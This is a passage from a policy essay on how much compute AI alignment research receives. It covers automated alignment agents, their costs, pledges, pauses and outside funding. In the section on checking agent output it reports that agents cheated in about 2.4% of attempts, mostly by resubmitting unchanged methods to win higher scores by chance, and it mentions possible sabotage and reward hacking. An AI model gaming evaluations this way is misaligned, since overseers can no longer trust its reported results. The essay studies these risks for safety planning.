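A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve results on every test to score above zero. They rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and did not let the agents copy answers from a stronger model.

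The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. On all seven failures these ideas covered, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

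The study was cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes 75 GPU-hours, or $225 at an assumed $3 an hour. A full search for one failure cost about $1,200, not counting the evaluations, the monitor and the literature survey. Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour, so eight hours spent on a single human idea also cost $1,200.

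At about $5 an hour for an agent and its training runs, automated research would not strain a developer's budget. Spending $30 million a week would keep more than 35,000 agents working around the clock. But the cost depends on how long each experiment takes. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when models work on a task for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them. If each test required training a 100-billion-parameter model from scratch, the same $30 million would pay for about two tests.

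In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This setup is closer to what a developer needs, because AI systems may have to align successors more capable than themselves. However, the score covers only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was working on.

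### What more compute cannot buy

These agents succeeded on problems that researchers already knew how to measure. In another version of the paper, Chen and colleagues chose the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) and claimed only to have "largely" preserved the models' general abilities. The agents have no measure to improve when nobody has a test for a failure. Chen and colleagues expect feedback to be easier to obtain for capabilities, so splitting compute equally between safety and capabilities might not produce equal progress.

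*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) raises a more serious problem. Even if the agents are not sabotaging the work, their research may look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would then wrongly believe it had succeeded, which is worse than finding no solution and knowing that it had failed.

More agents would not necessarily help, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Averaging 100 results cuts independent random errors to a tenth, but does not reduce an error that all 100 share. Chen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using a benchmark to judge whether a method works, but a benchmark can also miss the behaviour that matters.

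Someone also has to check the agents' output. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. At the same rates, 35,000 agents would produce more than three million attempts a week, nearly 90,000 of them involving cheating. A safety team that gets more agents needs more people and better methods to check their work, and its request for compute should include both.

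For automated research, a pledge should also include two more terms. The alignment team needs the right to use the company's best internal models as researchers, since 10,000 chips are much less useful running last year's agents. The company should also measure its contribution by the chips those agents use, rather than by what it would charge customers for the same work. Anthropic averages about $6.80 in revenue per dollar of compute used to serve customers. At that ratio, agent time priced at $4 takes about 60 cents of compute, so a company that reported list prices could overstate its contribution almost sevenfold.

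### Promises about a critical moment

Some plans, like OpenAI's for the Superalignment team, leave much of the safety research until AI systems are good enough to do it. More recent plans would slow capability research when it becomes dangerous and use the extra time for safety work. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI development.

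IFP suggests defining pacing as a process in which policymakers identify the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, policymakers would encourage it to move compute and staff from those activities either to safety and resilience research or to customers and new applications. Safety teams would not be guaranteed any of these resources, because a company could comply by selling more of its existing models. IFP lists as open questions how the freed resources would best be used and whether the government should influence that choice.

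People also disagree about when safety research needs compute most. AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable late in the transition to highly capable AI, because the risk is greater then and the AI systems are better at alignment research. In Gan's model, by contrast, devoting more compute to safety early lowers the risk of catastrophe. The risk is 57.7% with a constant safety share of 14.8%, but 52.1% if the share is 25.8% until capabilities have covered 30% of the distance to the endpoint and 5% after that. Both options reduce service to customers by the same amount.

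Gan's result may not hold if better models raise the productivity of safety research fast enough, as supporters of automated research expect. Nobody yet knows how fast it will rise. But a promise of late compute is much easier to break. The table compares two promises that provide the same total compute when a company's capacity doubles every six months over an 18-month transition, as in Gan's scenario. One unit-month is the company's starting capacity for one month.

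| Promise | First 12 months | Last 6 months | Total | Total if the company gives only 5% in the last 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, then 25% for the last 6 months | 1.3 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| 16.4% throughout | 4.3 | 5.7 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

Researchers lose 70% of their compute under the late promise if the company does not deliver the increase, compared with 40% under the constant share. Because the company is growing, the constant share provides more than half of its total compute in the last six months, so researchers do not need a separate promise to have a lot of compute late in the transition.

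The company will also have more reason to break its promise at that point, because its chips and agents can then do the most to advance its own capabilities and a rival may be close behind. Safety researchers' threats to resign may carry less weight, because AI agents may be doing much of their work by then. Enforcement may also be too slow. If the company reports each quarter's compute one quarter late, up to six months, a third of the transition in this example, can pass before anyone outside sees a shortfall.

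A team that wants a late increase should therefore treat it as an addition to the share of compute it already receives, and settle the details long in advance. The agreement should name the measurement that triggers the increase, who takes that measurement, and which capability projects will lose chips. The company could also rehearse, for instance by moving 10% of its research chips to alignment for one week each year. A rehearsal would show whether the team has experiments ready and whether the chips can be moved, though it would not bind the company to deliver the increase later. If executives refuse to rehearse, the team has some reason to doubt the larger promise.

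### Chips that a pause sets free

The simplest kind of training pause could take compute away from alignment researchers, even though it would free chips they otherwise have to compete for. One option from AI Futures Project would require companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. This would stop alignment experiments along with capability research. The group would like to reserve a minimum amount of compute for safety research, but notes that this would complicate a pause because regulators struggle to tell safety research from capability research.

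OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 are evidence that safety can benefit from a pause, since the company shifted resources towards safety, according to Heath. But those resources could include engineers as well as chips, and could go to security work as well as alignment. The same events interrupted research computing, so a pause that follows a security incident can delay alignment experiments before it helps them.

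Chips freed during a pause would probably go to Anthropic's customers, who already want more compute than the company has, unless those customers can't use them. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as Gan notes, that it may hold infrastructure poorly suited to its needs if those needs change. Clusters built for training might be an example. They would earn little from customers during a pause, so lending them to alignment researchers would cost the company little.

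A pledge could give alignment research priority on any chips that a pause frees. If a company with 100 units of compute stopped using 40 of them for two weeks, the freed capacity would equal what an alignment team with a five-unit allocation gets in 16 weeks. The team could use it only if its experiments were ready to start, so it should keep a list of large jobs that management has postponed, with the code already tested on smaller models.

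### What reaches researchers outside

Researchers outside the companies get some help from developers, governments and philanthropists. The Alignment Project, a global fund that the UK AI Security Institute created, is one of the largest dedicated sources of money for independent work. In a July 2025 post reproduced by LatestLY (2025), Anthropic said it would contribute compute to the fund but did not say how much. In February 2026 OpenAI promised $7.5 million, which brought the total to more than £27 million ($34 million), according to Business Today. Projects typically receive £50,000 to £1 million and may also get computing resources and expert advice.

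*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes funding of a similar size for one independent safety organisation. FAR.AI's main supporters include philanthropic funders and the AI Safety Fund, which the developers' Frontier Model Forum supports.

The table compares these sums with OpenAI's compute budget. Epoch AI reports that Brockman testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $5.7 million an hour. The GPU-hour figures assume a price of $2 per GPU-hour and that the recipients spend all the money on chips, although they also pay salaries.

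| Funding | Amount | H100 GPU-hours | Equivalent time at OpenAI's rate of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, smallest typical award | $63,000 | 31,500 | 40 seconds |
| Alignment Project, largest typical award | $1.26 million | 630,000 | 13 minutes |
| OpenAI's contribution to the project | $7.5 million | 3.75 million | 79 minutes |
| FAR.AI, commitments in 2025 | over $30 million | 15 million | just over 5 hours |
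| Alignment Project, total | $34 million | 17 million | 6 hours |

The whole Alignment Project is worth about as much as one week of Anthropic's safety compute, but its largest awards could still pay for serious experiments. With £1 million, a team could buy more than twice the 300,000 GPU-hours in the quarterly request costed earlier. The smallest award would cover about a tenth of that request, or some 50 searches like those in Anthropic's August study.

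Alignment researchers can also use publicly funded machines. Isambard-AI, a research computer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. It has about 0.3% as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and alignment researchers share the machine with many other scientists. The Center for AI Safety's 80 older chips are only for safety research, but together they have the computing power of about 25 H100s. Cloud companies also offer researchers credits, but these typically expire after a set time, so they suit short projects better than multi-year programmes.

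Developers could change this at little cost to themselves. AI Futures Project would let companies meet its safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits. One percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 17,400 H100-equivalents. Renting that many chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour would cost roughly $305 million, nine times the Alignment Project's total.

Outsiders can still get chips without going through developers. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together had less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. A government or foundation with enough money can rent from the rest. But OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the industry. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, the top two companies start with 20% of the world's compute, increase it a third faster than everyone else each year, and would use about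 80% within five years. Public funders who want independent capacity may find it cheaper and easier to secure now than later.

### Dependence on the donor

Researchers who rely on a developer's compute risk losing it. OpenAI's $7.5 million is about 22% of the Alignment Project's total, so losing a similar contribution in a later round would shrink the fund but not close it. OpenAI said that its money does not influence how the fund selects projects. This is better than direct grants, because a researcher whose findings embarrass OpenAI does not have to ask the company for the next award.

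FAR.AI similarly says that having several funders helps it stay independent while working with frontier developers. Mixed funding protects a group less if all its funders depend on the same industry. A donor that provides time on its own systems may also be able to see what researchers are testing, and can switch off their access. Paying researchers in advance, or renting chips from another company in their name, avoids both problems.

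Access to models is a separate limit that money alone cannot remove. Most of the main experiments in Anthropic's August study used open models with two to seven billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues published their code, so an outside group could repeat that work for a modest sum. The other experiment used an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 that only Anthropic could provide, so an outside group could not have run it without the company's permission, however many chips the group had.

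Automated research adds another form of dependence, because the best AI agents for research are the developers' own models. Outsiders can pay to use a model once the company sells access to it, but the company may have been using it internally for months by then. The company could also raise the price or restrict certain kinds of research. IFP warns more generally that automated research could widen the gap between the models that companies use themselves and those the public can use. Outside safety researchers would then be using weaker agents to check the work of stronger ones.

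A developer that wants independent scrutiny should donate chips and model access together. Experiments on unreleased models have to run inside its secure systems, and most of a compute pledge will probably stay there too. A smaller part should go to outsiders, chosen by someone other than the developer, for work the developer has less reason to fund, such as replicating its safety results or looking for errors in them. This work needs fewer chips than the original research if the outsiders can choose which results to check.

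### Research that needs few chips

Some alignment research can continue whatever developers decide. The Alignment Project's planned portfolio includes economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity, the study of how hard it is to solve different problems. A cryptographer looking for a way to verify the work of a more capable system may need little more than time and colleagues. OpenAI said such work is also worth supporting because it could still matter if today's dominant methods do not scale. The company said outside teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap".

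This work is a useful hedge because it can continue if a developer cuts its safety compute or chip prices rise, either of which could stop research on large models. It may also help catch the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues, because people who have spent years on the theory of oversight are better placed to find a hidden mistake in an automated result than people who have only supervised agents.

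Theoretical work cannot replace experiments. A proof about an idealised system may not apply to a real model, and someone eventually has to test the idea on models that developers control. Theory also develops slowly, so funders have to start supporting it before a compute shortage begins. The £1 million that would buy 630,000 GPU-hours would instead pay a small group of theorists for several years. A funder that cannot get access to frontier models would probably do better to spend the money on theorists.
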